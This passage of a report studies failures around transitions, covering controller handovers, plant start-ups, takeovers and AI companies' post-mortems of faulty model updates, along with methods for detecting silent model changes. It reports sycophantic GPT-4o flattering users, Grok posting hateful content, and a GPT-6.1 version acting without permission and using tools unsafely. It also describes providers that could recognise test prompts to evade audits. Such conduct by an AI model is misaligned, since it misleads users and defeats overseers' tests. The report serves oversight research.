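Across the later periods combined, the rate was about 3.6 per 100,000 controllers in each ten minutes, so the rate ratio for the first ten minutes is almost exactly 1. Allowing for chance, the data are consistent with a rate in the first ten minutes anywhere from about 25% lower to about 40% higher than in the later periods. The peak that had long worried the agency mostly reflected how many controllers were at work.

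Bailey suggests that handovers might still explain 14 of the 52 early errors, because the error rate drops from 0.004% in the first ten minutes to 0.003% in the next ten. Most of that drop comes from rounding. The difference between the unrounded rates in the table accounts for only four or five errors, and the rate rises again in the following ten minutes.

The study counts controllers rather than aircraft, so if controllers tend to change over when traffic is light, the risk per aircraft could still be higher after a handover. The handovers were also well rehearsed. The incoming controller watches the traffic before taking over, and the outgoing one is supposed to stay briefly afterwards to check for problems. Like the HandiCAP trial, the study is therefore evidence only about practised handovers. AI companies could still copy the method by recording when each on-call engineer starts and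 finishes, including on days when nothing goes wrong.

The results for pilots and controllers may differ because newcomers have different things to learn in each job. A relief controller takes over a familiar job from the person who was just doing it. Two pilots who have just met also have to learn how the other works, which a briefing can't teach them.

### Starting up a plant

Chemical plants are often said to be most dangerous when they start up. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Investigations of Incidents during Startups and Shutdowns* gives the fivefold figure mentioned earlier and a second finding from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, that most incidents happen during start-ups, which take up only a small part of a plant's life.

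These figures are difficult to reconcile if "five times" refers to a rate. At five times the normal rate, start-ups would cause half of all incidents only if they took up a sixth of the time, which is not a small part. If "five times" instead compares numbers of incidents, the rate ratio must be much higher. It would be 245 if start-ups took up 2% of the time. The original figure comes from a 1992 survey of large property losses, so it may not apply to smaller incidents.

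The Board also cites a 2010 study that found half of refinery incidents happened during start-ups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. Those periods would have 9 times the incident rate of normal running if they took up 10% of operating time, and 19 times if they took up 5%. Start-ups are almost certainly more dangerous than normal running, but the size of the difference can't be calculated without knowing their share of operating time.

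In 2008, a runaway reaction at a Bayer CropScience plant in West Virginia blew up a pressure vessel and killed two people. The company was restarting a unit after replacing both the vessel and the control system used to monitor the process. It had not applied its usual pre-start review to the new control system, tested and calibrated the equipment, or adequately trained the operators. An AI company that replaced a model and its monitoring dashboard in the same week would take a similar risk, because staff who saw a strange reading might not know whether the problem was in the model or the dashboard.

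People can also overlook equipment they believe is out of use. At First Chemical Corporation in Mississippi in 2002, staff thought they had isolated a distillation column that had been idle for five weeks. Steam leaking through its valves heated the chemicals left inside until they exploded, injuring three workers. A retired AI model could pose a similar problem if some customers can still reach it after its monitors have moved to its replacement.

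### New staff in nursing homes

American nursing homes lose staff so quickly that researchers can study turnover in thousands of them at once. *Administrator turnover and quality of care in nursing homes* put the annual turnover of administrators, who run the homes, at 43%. Homes with higher administrator turnover had more residents with pressure ulcers and more on psychoactive drugs. But a badly run home may both neglect its residents and drive away its administrators. The Upjohn Institute's *When nurses leave nursing homes, patient care suffers even more than suspected* says most studies of staff turnover don't account for poor management. It reports that when Antwi and Bowblis tried to correct for such hidden factors, their results suggested that losing nurses does more harm than earlier studies had implied.

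*Health Care Staff Turnover and Quality of Care at Nursing Homes* (2023) compares each home with itself at different times. It uses payroll records from 13,826 homes between April 2017 and December 2019 to calculate the share of hours worked by people hired in the previous 90 days. When that share was 10 percentage points higher among nursing staff in the two weeks before an inspection, inspectors recorded 0.24 more violations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.40), an increase of about 4% over the average of 5.98 per inspection.

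New hires made up 15% of nursing staff on average. Even if they caused the whole difference, they would account for only about 0.36 violations per inspection, or 6% of the total. This is fairly good evidence of a real but small effect. Inspectors look for violations whether or not the staff are new, so detection bias should be less of a problem than with voluntary incident reports. The study also controlled for staffing levels and new administrators. It could not rule out temporary problems, such as a financial crisis that drives out nurses and worsens care in the same month.

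Lower turnover may not always be better. In *Nursing Home Staff Turnover*, Castle, Engberg and Men (2007) surveyed 2,840 homes and found higher quality in those with medium turnover than in those with high turnover, but the evidence for reducing turnover further was mixed. This may be because some of the people who leave were doing the job badly.

The size of these effects probably does not carry over to AI, since nurses provide care as well as monitor it. The payroll measure could be more useful, especially for AI safety teams that lose people one at a time. A company could track the share of monitoring hours worked by people who joined in the past 90 days and see whether missed alerts rise with it. The same measure would work for leaders. In the nursing homes, 11.6% of administrators were new hires in an average week, so if the change of administrator made no difference, about 11.6% of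 serious failures would happen under a new one.

### Short disruption and lasting change

A new owner or leader can affect safety in two ways. Staff may be confused for a few weeks about who does what, or the organisation may be run differently for years, for example with fewer people. Only the confusion is a problem of the handover itself. Extra cover during the change might prevent it, but would not fix permanently low staffing.

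The invented figures below show how the two would look in an organisation that had ten failures a month before a takeover.

| What happens after the takeover | Failures in the first month | Failures in each later month | Change in the yearly total | First month compared with later months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short disruption | 20 | 10 | Up 8% | 2 times |
| Lasting decline in safety | 13 | 13 | Up 30% | The same |
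| Disruption, then improvement | 20 | 8 | Down 10% | 2.5 times |

Yearly totals alone would show a modest problem in the first organisation and none in the third, even though failures doubled in both during the first month. Telling these cases apart requires monthly or weekly counts from before the takeover and from after things have settled.

In a single organisation, a lasting rise could still come from the handover, because a broken alert can go unrepaired for years. But across many organisations, the average effect of such lapses should fade as people find and fix them. If the average stays high for years, the more likely cause is how the new owners run the organisations.

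### Private equity takeovers

The best evidence on new owners concerns private equity firms, which buy companies and aim to sell them later at a profit. *Corporate Profits and the Health of Americans* summarises the best-known hospital study, which Kannan and colleagues published in JAMA in 2023. It reports that adverse events such as falls and infections among Medicare patients, most of whom are over 65, rose by 25.4% at hospitals after private equity firms bought them, compared with hospitals they had not bought. The comparison removes trends that affected all hospitals, but it does not rule out that investors chose hospitals that were about to get worse anyway.

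That one percentage also cannot show whether the harm came from a chaotic first few months or from years of cost-cutting. *Corporate Profits and the Health of Americans* attributes the harm to the pursuit of profit, which would last beyond those first months.

A takeover can also change which patients a hospital treats. *The Impact of Private Equity Hospital Acquisitions on Maternal Health for Medicaid* (Jiao, 2025) compared 66 acquired hospitals with 290 similar ones. At the acquired hospitals, the share of births covered by Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, fell by 12%. A hospital that treats fewer poor patients may report fewer complications even if its care is no better.

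Other takeovers seem to have done little harm. Dixit, Philips and colleagues (2026), in *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations*, found no clinically meaningful change in hospital admissions and slightly fewer emergency department visits after private equity firms bought primary care practices. Admissions are an indirect measure of a family doctor's work, but the result is a reason to doubt that a change of owner is dangerous in itself.

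*Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020), a large study, found that workplaces became safer after private equity firms bought their parent companies, which had been listed on the US stock market. It covered buyouts between 1997 and 2007 and compared each affected workplace with up to five others of similar size in the same industry, from four years before the buyout to four years after. Before the buyouts, about 6.7 injuries occurred per 100 employees each year. Afterwards the rate fell by 11% to 15% relative to the comparison workplaces. The two groups had followed similar trends until then, so the buyers probably had not simply picked companies that were already getting safer.

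After a buyout, government inspectors who arrived unannounced were also 22% to 29% less likely to find serious violations, which suggests that the lower injury rate was not only a result of companies reporting fewer injuries. Job cuts were concentrated in the safer workplaces, so the new owners did not simply eliminate dangerous jobs. Executives told Cohn and colleagues that the new owners had introduced closer monitoring throughout the company and, in some cases, collected more information about safety.

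The injury rate did not change in the first year after the buyout. It fell in the second and stayed lower through the fourth, as one would expect if the way the companies were run had changed lastingly. However, the study does not measure the first few weeks. Its main estimate excludes the year of the buyout because the company had two owners that year, and annual figures would not show a single bad month anyway. These companies could have gone through a disruption followed by an improvement, as in the last row of the table.

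Injuries fell less at companies where the chief executive was replaced. A new chief executive may have disrupted safety work, but buyers may also have replaced chief executives at companies that were in worse shape and harder to improve. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations, a common difficulty in research on leaders.

If a new head of safety at an AI company monitored its systems more closely, detection bias could make the company look less safe even if the systems were behaving better. Cohn and colleagues were able to check companies' own injury records against surprise inspections. An AI company could get a similar check by having outsiders run the same tests on its systems, without notice to staff, before and after the new leader arrives.

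## AI companies' own reports on faulty updates

AI companies seldom explain their failures in public, but a few have described individual faulty updates in detail, usually after many users had complained. The fullest accounts cover a flattering version of ChatGPT in April 2025, offensive posts by the chatbot Grok in May and July of that year, and two periods in which Anthropic's Claude models gave worse answers. The ChatGPT and Grok failures raised safety concerns, while Claude's mainly affected quality. Each failure involved a change to the system, and none of the companies mentions a change in the people monitoring it. The accounts therefore provide evidence about new versions and settings, but little evidence about reorganised teams.

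### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an updated version of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, or too agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Some wanted very personal advice, so the company saw the sycophancy as a possible risk to mental health as well as an annoyance.

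OpenAI trains its chat models partly by having them write answers, scoring the answers with several reward signals, and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so the new reward probably pushed the model further toward agreeing with users.

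The update did well in automated tests and in an A/B test, where the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off but did not name sycophancy as the problem. None of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy, although the company had researchers working on related matters such as emotional reliance. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI weighed its testers' unease against the good test results, released the update, and later said this was "the wrong call".

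OpenAI staff watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they knew something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm. They began a rollback on Monday 28 April, which took about 24 hours. The faulty version was in use for about five days, and OpenAI took about three days to recognise the problem.

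OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behaviour problems block a release even when metrics look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early, give testers' impressions more weight, and announce even subtle updates, which it had not done this time.

The update introduced a new fault, but the lack of a sycophancy test was an older oversight gap, since earlier versions had also been released without one. The update may also have weakened a check that OpenAI did have. Its A/B tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other things, and the company had just trained the model on the same kind of clicks. A model trained to win approval will tend to score well on measures of approval whether or not its answers have improved.

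OpenAI also reports, unusually, that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in just under a year. If the faulty update was one of them, one in five went badly enough to need a public explanation. With so few updates, though, the underlying failure rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 70%.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Claude Code is Anthropic's tool for writing software with its Claude models. In spring 2026, users complained that it had got worse. The complaints lasted six weeks, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. At least one of them was in effect on about 41 of the 47 days between 4 March and 20 April.

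| Change | In effect | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March–7 April | Shorter waits, since the program sometimes seemed frozen | Users found Claude less intelligent |
| Clearing old reasoning after an idle hour | 26 March–10 April | Faster and cheaper restarts | A bug kept clearing it |
| Instruction to write less | 16–20 April | A new model, Opus 4.7, was wordy | Lower coding quality |

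Anthropic deliberately reduced the default reasoning setting after its tests showed that the lower setting was slightly less intelligent but much faster for most tasks. A message in the program explained the change, and users could choose the higher setting, but most kept the default. The company reversed the decision after more complaints.

The fault in clearing old reasoning was accidental. Claude writes out its reasoning as it works, and Claude Code normally sends this back with every new request so that the model has the reasons for its earlier edits. Anthropic keeps a temporary copy of recent requests so that the next one takes less processing, but the copy expires when a session is idle. Engineers therefore wanted Claude Code to drop old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour, then go back to keeping the full record.

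Instead, the program deleted Claude's earlier reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the latest block. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of using a tool, even the reasoning behind the current step was lost. Claude kept working with less and less record of what it was doing and why. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool. The repeated deletions also made the temporary copies useless, which Anthropic thinks is why some people reached their usage limits faster than expected.

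This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments then made it harder to reproduce. One ran only on internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested versions meant for the public. They needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. When they later used two models to review the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug when given enough of the surrounding code, but its predecessor, Opus 4.6, did not.

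The instruction to write less limited Claude to 25 words between actions and 100 words in final answers unless a task needed more. Engineers wrote it while preparing for Opus 4.7, but it also reached users of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Counting failures only among customers who had switched to the new model would have missed this harm to those still using older models.

Several weeks of internal testing had revealed no problem with the instruction. Engineers found the problem only when they removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus models. A drop of that size is easy to miss. If two equally good versions of a model each solve about 60% of tasks, their scores on separate sets of 500 tasks will typically differ by two or three percentage points by chance.

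Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first neither its tests nor its employees' use of the product reproduced the problems. The changes affected different users on different dates, so the complaints seemed inconsistent. A senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks", according to Fortune (2026), and some users felt "gaslit" by the company's response. The problems mainly affected quality, though Fortune also mentions security professionals who warned that worse code could be dangerous.

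Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use exactly the version that customers get. It also promised to test every prompt change on each model, use model-specific instructions only with the model they were written for, and release risky changes gradually, with a waiting period.

The instruction to write less was a new fault that the existing tests were too narrow to catch. The clearing bug was also new, and here monitoring did get weaker, because the display experiment hid the symptoms from the people looking for them. An older oversight gap was that many employees were using a version built for testing new features, so they learned little from daily use about the product that customers had.

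### Degraded Claude answers in August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a similar case from the year before, involving three bugs in the infrastructure that runs Claude.

The longest-lasting bug sent requests to the wrong servers. From 5 August 2025, about 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for an upcoming feature that handled much longer texts, and users got worse answers. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests across servers, which unintentionally sent many more to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Users whose requests had gone to a wrong server were likely to be sent there again, so the bug affected some people much more than others.

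On 25 August, a wrong setting began to corrupt answers. It occasionally made very unlikely words or characters likely, so the reply to a question in English could contain Thai or Chinese characters.

A third bug arose from a repair. In December 2024, engineers found that their software sometimes dropped the most probable next word, and they added a workaround. In late August 2025 they rewrote that code, believed they had fixed the cause, and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug in the compiler, the program that translates their code for the chips. Once it was gone, the software sometimes picked from a completely wrong set of words. This is an example of what Reason called a latent condition. A better briefing between colleagues would not have helped, because nobody knew the workaround had this second effect.

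Before releasing a change widely, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety tests, has engineers try the system, and gives the change to a small group of users. Anthropic says its tests missed the damage the bugs caused partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules also restrict engineers' access to conversations that users have not reported, which made the bugs harder to reproduce.

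Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual ones and opened an investigation only late in the month. To see why, suppose 1% of normal answers and 5% of degraded answers lead to a complaint (these rates are invented). When 0.8% of answers are degraded, complaints rise by only about 3%, which nobody would notice. When 16% are degraded, they rise by 64%. Complaints did jump on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect the jump with that day's change to the servers.

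Companies also have some reason to doubt complaints that a model has got worse. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, called the case notable because such complaints often turn out to be unfounded.

The misrouting lasted 30 days, until Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September. The fix did not reach all of the company's own services until 16 September. The corrupted output lasted about two and a half days on Opus 4.1 and eight days on Sonnet 4. Engineers rolled back the code that had exposed the compiler bug after about ten days on Haiku 3.5 and about eighteen days on Opus 3. Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, continuous testing on the live system, and better tools for investigating user reports. In 2026, users again noticed faults before Anthropic's tests detected them, this time in Claude Code rather than in the servers.

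All three bugs affected output quality. The misrouting and the corrupted output were new faults, and the compiler bug was an old one that a change exposed. None of the changes seems to have disabled a monitor, but having three bugs at once made the complaints contradictory and so harder to trace to any one cause.

### Grok in May and July 2025

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, answers questions publicly on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May 2025, someone changed its system prompt to make it give a particular response on a political topic. According to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations for a few hours, including in a reply to a baseball podcast that had only asked about a player's statistics.

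Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes xAI's statement that its review process for prompts "was circumvented" when the change was made. The Decoder reports that xAI had given a similar explanation in February, when it blamed a former OpenAI employee. This time xAI promised to publish its prompts, stop individual employees from changing them without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

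The July failure was worse. Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that an update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July had brought discarded instructions back into use. Staff tested individual lines to find the cause. One line they blamed told Grok that it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, which encouraged it to add hateful posts to threads that already contained them. Knight Capital's failure was similar in that it also revived an old function.

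xAI's account may be incomplete. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, found that xAI had already edited Grok's published instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. If that edit contributed, the fault began days before the date xAI gives. The worst posts did come on 8 July, which fits xAI's version better, but the two changes could have worked together. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that language models do not precisely understand their system prompts. If so, reviewers could easily have read the offending lines without foreseeing their effect.

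xAI says its staff noticed the posts on the morning of 8 July. On the day itself, though, Grok's account thanked "the millions of users on X" for helping to identify the problem, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reports. The update had been live for 16 hours when xAI switched Grok off on X. It is unclear whether the monitoring team promised in May existed by then. If it did, it either missed what Grok was posting or lacked the authority to stop it. xAI said afterwards that it had deleted the old instructions and reworked the system, and it again promised to publish the prompt.

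Both incidents were clearly safety failures, because Grok was posting hateful content to a large audience. The May change introduced a fault and bypassed the review meant to catch it. The July update revived an old fault. Nothing suggests that this update weakened the monitoring, which may have been poor all along.

### How long each failure lasted

The table lists the failures in order of duration. Recognition time runs from the start of the fault until the company knew it had a problem, and is sometimes an estimate.

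| Failure | Concern | Recognised after | Ended after | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, May 2025 | Safety | Hours | Hours | New fault; review bypassed |
| Grok, July 2025 | Safety | Less than a day | 16 hours | Old fault revived |
| Claude Code, instruction to write less | Quality | Up to 4 days | 4 days | New fault |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Safety | 3 days | 5 days | New fault; possibly a weaker A/B test |
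| Claude, corrupted output | Quality | Less than 3 days on Opus 4.1 | 2.5 to 8 days | New fault |
| Claude Code, lost reasoning | Quality | More than a week to find the cause | 15 days | New fault; symptoms hidden from engineers |
| Claude, compiler bug | Quality | Up to 10 days | 10 to 18 days | Old fault exposed |
| Claude, misrouted requests | Quality | About 3 weeks | 30 days | New fault, later made worse |
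| Claude Code, less reasoning | Quality | Complaints began soon after | 34 days | Deliberate trade-off |

The safety failures ended within days, while several of the quality failures lasted for weeks. These safety failures were easy to notice because Grok posted in public and the flattering version of GPT-4o went to an enormous number of people at once. The misrouting was harder to notice because it affected fewer than one in a hundred requests for most of August. Companies may not catch other safety failures as quickly. If a model gave a few users slightly wrong advice about medicine doses, the problem could be as hard to notice as the misrouting, even though the harm could be serious.

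The table also leaves out failures that nobody has found. These may have lasted the longest, so an average of the known durations could be too short.

Every failure in the table began on the day of a change, so all of them fall inside a seven-day transition window when dated by their start. However, the misrouting was recognized only after the window had ended, and engineers found the cause of the lost reasoning only after it had ended.

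### Which failures companies explain

Every post-mortem described so far traces a failure to a change. This is not strong evidence that failures cluster around changes, because companies don't explain a random sample of their failures. Few public incident reports lead to a post-mortem, and Anthropic says it does not usually share so much technical detail. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) is more typical. This notice covers about two hours on 16 June 2026 when around a tenth of requests to some models failed, and it gives times and error rates but no cause.

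Companies tend to explain failures that have already become public, and users notice a sudden decline more readily than a slow one or a fault that a model has always had. OpenAI had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before April 2025, but published its analysis only after an update made the problem obvious.

Suppose a hypothetical company has 40 faults in a year, of which 20 appear suddenly after an update and 20 develop slowly. If it publishes explanations for half of the sudden faults and a tenth of the slow ones, readers see ten sudden faults and two slow ones. They would think that about 83% of faults follow updates, when the true figure is 50%.

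Post-mortems could also have the opposite bias, making automated monitors look worse than they are. When an automated alert catches a fault within minutes, few users notice and the company has little reason to write about it.

AI companies do sometimes explain faults that develop slowly. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models gradually came to mention goblins and similar creatures too often. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, staff found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, but this did not seem alarming. They linked the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality only after GPT-5.4 made it more noticeable. In training that personality, OpenAI had unintentionally rewarded metaphors about creatures, and the habit then spread to answers that did not use the personality. GPT-5.5 had already started training when staff found the cause,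 so it had the habit too.

OpenAI could trace the goblin mentions to ChatGPT's Nerdy personality because it knew how often each personality was used. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so it mentioned them about 78 times as often per answer as the rest of ChatGPT did. The fault was harmless, and the company explained it only after people started talking about it, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*. A gradual change in how a model answers questions about suicide would matter far more and be harder to find by counting a word.

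In the autumn of 2025, users complained that Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, had got worse around the launch of a new model on 15 September. OpenAI's report *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) says that a team spent a week testing possible causes and found only small ones. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that made answers switch language had affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. More sessions were also relying on automatic summaries of long conversations, which lowered the quality of the work. Part of the decline was therefore probably gradual, even though users associated it with the launch.

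The investigation missed at least one fault. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by the developer John Zachary Fitch, describes how a security feature released on 1 October deleted settings that some users' programs needed to find fast mathematical software. Their work still ran, but at least eleven times more slowly in the cases he measured. Diagnostic tools could not record the deletion because it happened before they started. Fitch reported the cause on 8 January 2026, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day, 100 days after the release. Fitch is describing his own success, but OpenAI credited him in its release notes. The fault is missing from OpenAI's account because OpenAI had not found it. Post-mortems can therefore leave out failures caused by updates as well as those that develop slowly.

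No comparable post-mortem of a faulty model update seems to have appeared in the second half of 2026, but OpenAI did discuss a model that it decided not to release. *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations* (Reece, 2026) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and at times used outside tools even when that might be unsafe. A newer version can therefore be less safe than the one it replaces, and tests before release can catch the problem. Outsiders would not have known to count this fault if OpenAI had kept its decision private.

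OpenAI now also publishes test results for at least some of the updates it releases. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers safety tests for an October update to two existing models, including on mental health and on whether the models obey restrictions. In April 2025, OpenAI had not even announced the GPT-4o update in advance. If companies published such results for every update and later added the faults that came to light, outsiders could at least calculate what share of updates caused a known failure.

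## What outsiders can measure when a model or its supplier changes

Outsiders can investigate a faulty update without waiting for the company to explain it. They can check whether the company's documents identify the version it is running, send the model the same questions every day to see whether the answers change, and run safety tests on old and new versions. These methods can date a change and sometimes show that a new version is less safe than the old one, but they reveal little about who was monitoring the system at the time.

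### Whether the model in use is the one tested

Most large AI developers publish results from safety tests of their models. Customers can rely on those results only if the model answering their requests is the one the developer tested. *Silent Updates*, by Sophia Abraham and Ben Bucknall, examines whether outsiders can verify this. A silent update is a change to a deployed system's behaviour that the company does not publicly tie to a named version and date. The company might retrain the model, edit the system prompt, adjust a content filter or send some requests to a different model.

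Abraham and Bucknall scored nine developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, on 29 questions about their public documents and services. They also scored seven hosts, companies that sell access to models from several developers. One person did all the scoring, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported the scores. The results depend on the difference between a snapshot, which is one fixed version of a model with its own identifier, and an alias, which is a name that stays the same while the version behind it changes.

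| What the developer does | Developers out of nine |
|---|---|
| Gives its models version numbers or dates | 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documents how to call a fixed snapshot | 5 |
| Publishes a list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot it tested | 1, in part |
| Lets outsiders confirm that the model they are using is the one it tested | 0 |

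DeepSeek has offered a model under the alias "deepseek-chat" since May 2024. Over nineteen months, it put ten documented releases behind that name. A company that tested the model once and kept using that alias would have received a new version about every two months. DeepSeek announced these releases, so customers who read the notes could have tested again. Researchers could also use the release dates to define transition windows. Seven-day windows after each of the ten releases would cover about 12% of the nineteen months.

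GPT-5 is a harder case, although OpenAI published a forty-page safety report on it. The report gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", which name lines of models that change over time. Customers can call a dated snapshot such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but the report does not specify which snapshot OpenAI tested. An auditor who repeated a test and got a worse score could not tell whether the model had got worse or OpenAI had tested a different version.

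Anthropic comes closest to closing this gap. It says in its report on Claude Opus 4.7 that the tests used the final released snapshot. But some of the report's figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest found across several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Customers also have to trust Anthropic that the service runs the tested snapshot with the same instructions and filters.

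The public can find out even less about chatbots. Seven of the nine developers run a chatbot alongside the service they sell to programmers, and none discloses which snapshot the chatbot uses. The flattering version of GPT-4o reached most of its users through a chatbot.

These gaps mean that outsiders cannot check what a company is running, but they are not evidence that the company skipped its tests or secretly swapped the model. The company may keep exact internal records of its tests and model changes. Abraham and Bucknall propose rules for which changes companies should have to disclose, and argue that better disclosure is technically possible. The model host Replicate already identifies each version by a hash, a code calculated from its contents, and keeps old versions available.

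### Detecting an unannounced change

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently without having changed. Testers therefore send a fixed set of prompts many times, repeat this later, and calculate how often an unchanged model would produce a difference as large as the one they found. For example, a model might answer "yes" to a question 60 times out of 100 in May and 45 out of 100 in June. An unchanged model would produce a gap that large about 3.4% of the time. That may be acceptable for a single test, but someone who ran the test every hour would get about 300 false alarms a year.

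In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared versions of ChatGPT on several sets of questions. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that the comparison took thousands of queries and that the versions were publicly identified as different. The study could therefore show how much versions differ, but it did not test for unannounced changes. A later project tried to test five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

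*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) needed far fewer queries to test whether hosts were running Meta's Llama models as Meta had released them. Anyone can download Llama, so the researchers had a reliable original for comparison. In the summer of 2024, 11 of the 31 hosted versions tested gave a different pattern of answers from the original. The test used about ten answers per prompt and typically had a 77% chance of detecting a known alteration.

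Chauvin and colleagues found a much cheaper signal in the probabilities a model calculates for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Some services report these probabilities for the most likely tokens. The test sends the letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the logarithms of the reported probabilities. It averages them over a batch of requests and compares the result with the averages from a later batch. To judge whether the difference could be chance, it repeatedly shuffles all the readings into two random groups and counts how often those groups differ by at least as much.

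The researchers tried this on 290 deliberately altered versions of five small models. Given one altered and one unaltered model, the test would rate the altered one as more changed about 92% of the time. At the prices OpenAI charged for GPT-4.1, checking a model every hour would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' method. The main drawback is that only 23% of the services Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, reported the probabilities.

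They then monitored 189 endpoints, meaning particular models as sold by particular providers, for more than four months. To avoid false alarms, they counted only shifts far larger than an endpoint's usual variation. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. OpenAI's endpoints had none in a combined 6.9 years of observation. At the average rate they would have had about six, so this is unlikely to be luck. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models that anyone can download, which one might expect to be the most stable. The researchers could not confirm the changes with the providers. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of the latter, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

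*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that needs only the text of the replies. With randomness set as low as possible, a model gives the same first word every time for most prompts, and a small change to the model rarely alters it. For a few prompts, though, two words are tied as the most likely first word, and the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, so that one of the words stops appearing.

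If a model is equally likely to answer a prompt with either of two words, three replies will all match a quarter of the time by luck. The chance of this happening with five such prompts on the same day is about one in a thousand. Chauvin and colleagues therefore used five prompts with three replies each, and counted a change only if it lasted at least four days. On altered models, this test was about as accurate as the one based on probabilities, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year.

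In 23 days, 8 of the 53 monitored endpoints changed. A public changelog confirmed one case, in which the host Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. This rate is equivalent to about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the 2025 study, but the two studies covered different endpoints and counted changes by different rules.

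These tests can easily miss a fault that affects only a few requests. When Anthropic's bug began sending 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, a tester who sent 50 requests would have had only about a one in three chance of getting an affected answer. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) considers providers that deliberately send only some requests to a different model to hide the substitution. Such a provider could also recognise test prompts and use the genuine model only for those, so the paper recommends prompts that look like ordinary traffic.

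Testers may also break their contracts by benchmarking a model. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers have terms that forbid this or could be read as forbidding it. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause about competing products, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among the reasons.

A detected change is not necessarily dangerous, since it could come from new hardware, a repaired bug or a safer model. Detection provides the date needed to study a transition window, but finding out whether the change did harm requires a different kind of test.

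### Whether newer versions are safer

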